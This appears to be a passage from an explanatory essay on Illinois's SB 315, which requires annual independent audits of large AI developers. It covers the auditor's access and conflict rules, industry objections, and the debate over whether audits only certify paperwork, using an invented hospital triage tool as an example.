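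Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. New York's law requires only one audit, WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports. The Illinois audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

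The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and to other material she reasonably needs. The developer may make her read this material on site and forbid her to take notes. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and her fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays her, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. Her report must include her methods and any conflicts of interest or material departures from the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

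Much of the auditor's work is checking whether the developer keeps its own promises. The law lists what a safety framework must cover but lets each developer define its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, so two companies could both pass while applying very different standards. The audits also cover only catastrophic risks, such as a model's part in a weapons attack or cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so a hospital can't take a clean report as evidence that a triage tool built on the same model finds bleeds.

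TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. His reply addresses whether there are enough capable auditors but not what standard they should apply. The objection applies less to simple questions, such as whether the developer did the risk assessment it promised, than to the question of whether its safeguards are good enough.

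Six leading companies made a much looser commitment on September 29, 2026, when they signed a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

### Do audits only certify paperwork?

Critics worry that companies will learn to produce the documents auditors want without making their systems any safer. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Certification of a management system is especially open to this objection. The invented hospital could earn a certificate by perfectly following a written procedure for counting misses every quarter, even though the procedure would often fail to detect a sharp rise in misses.

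Checking documents still has some value. An auditor who asks for the withdrawal procedure may discover that the hospital doesn't have one. A written claim can also be used against the company that made it. Illinois, for instance, prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor's report could show that a statement was false.

Requiring auditors to test what the documents describe would answer the critics better. At the hypothetical hospital, an auditor could slip copies of known urgent scans into the tool's workload and check whether radiologists read each one within the promised eight hours, even if the tool marks it as routine. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessment has already led developers to address safety problems, which government institutes in Britain and the United States found in models before release.

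An audit opinion about an AI system can also become misleading within days if the company changes the model or its filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each opinion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when they no longer do. They suggest reviewing slow-moving matters, such as who can stop a release, once or twice a year, reviewing the system again after a major update or a serious incident, and using software to check continuously for smaller changes. For the invented tool, the audit of version 3 would lapse on the day the hospital installed version 4, even if the certificate was valid for another two years.
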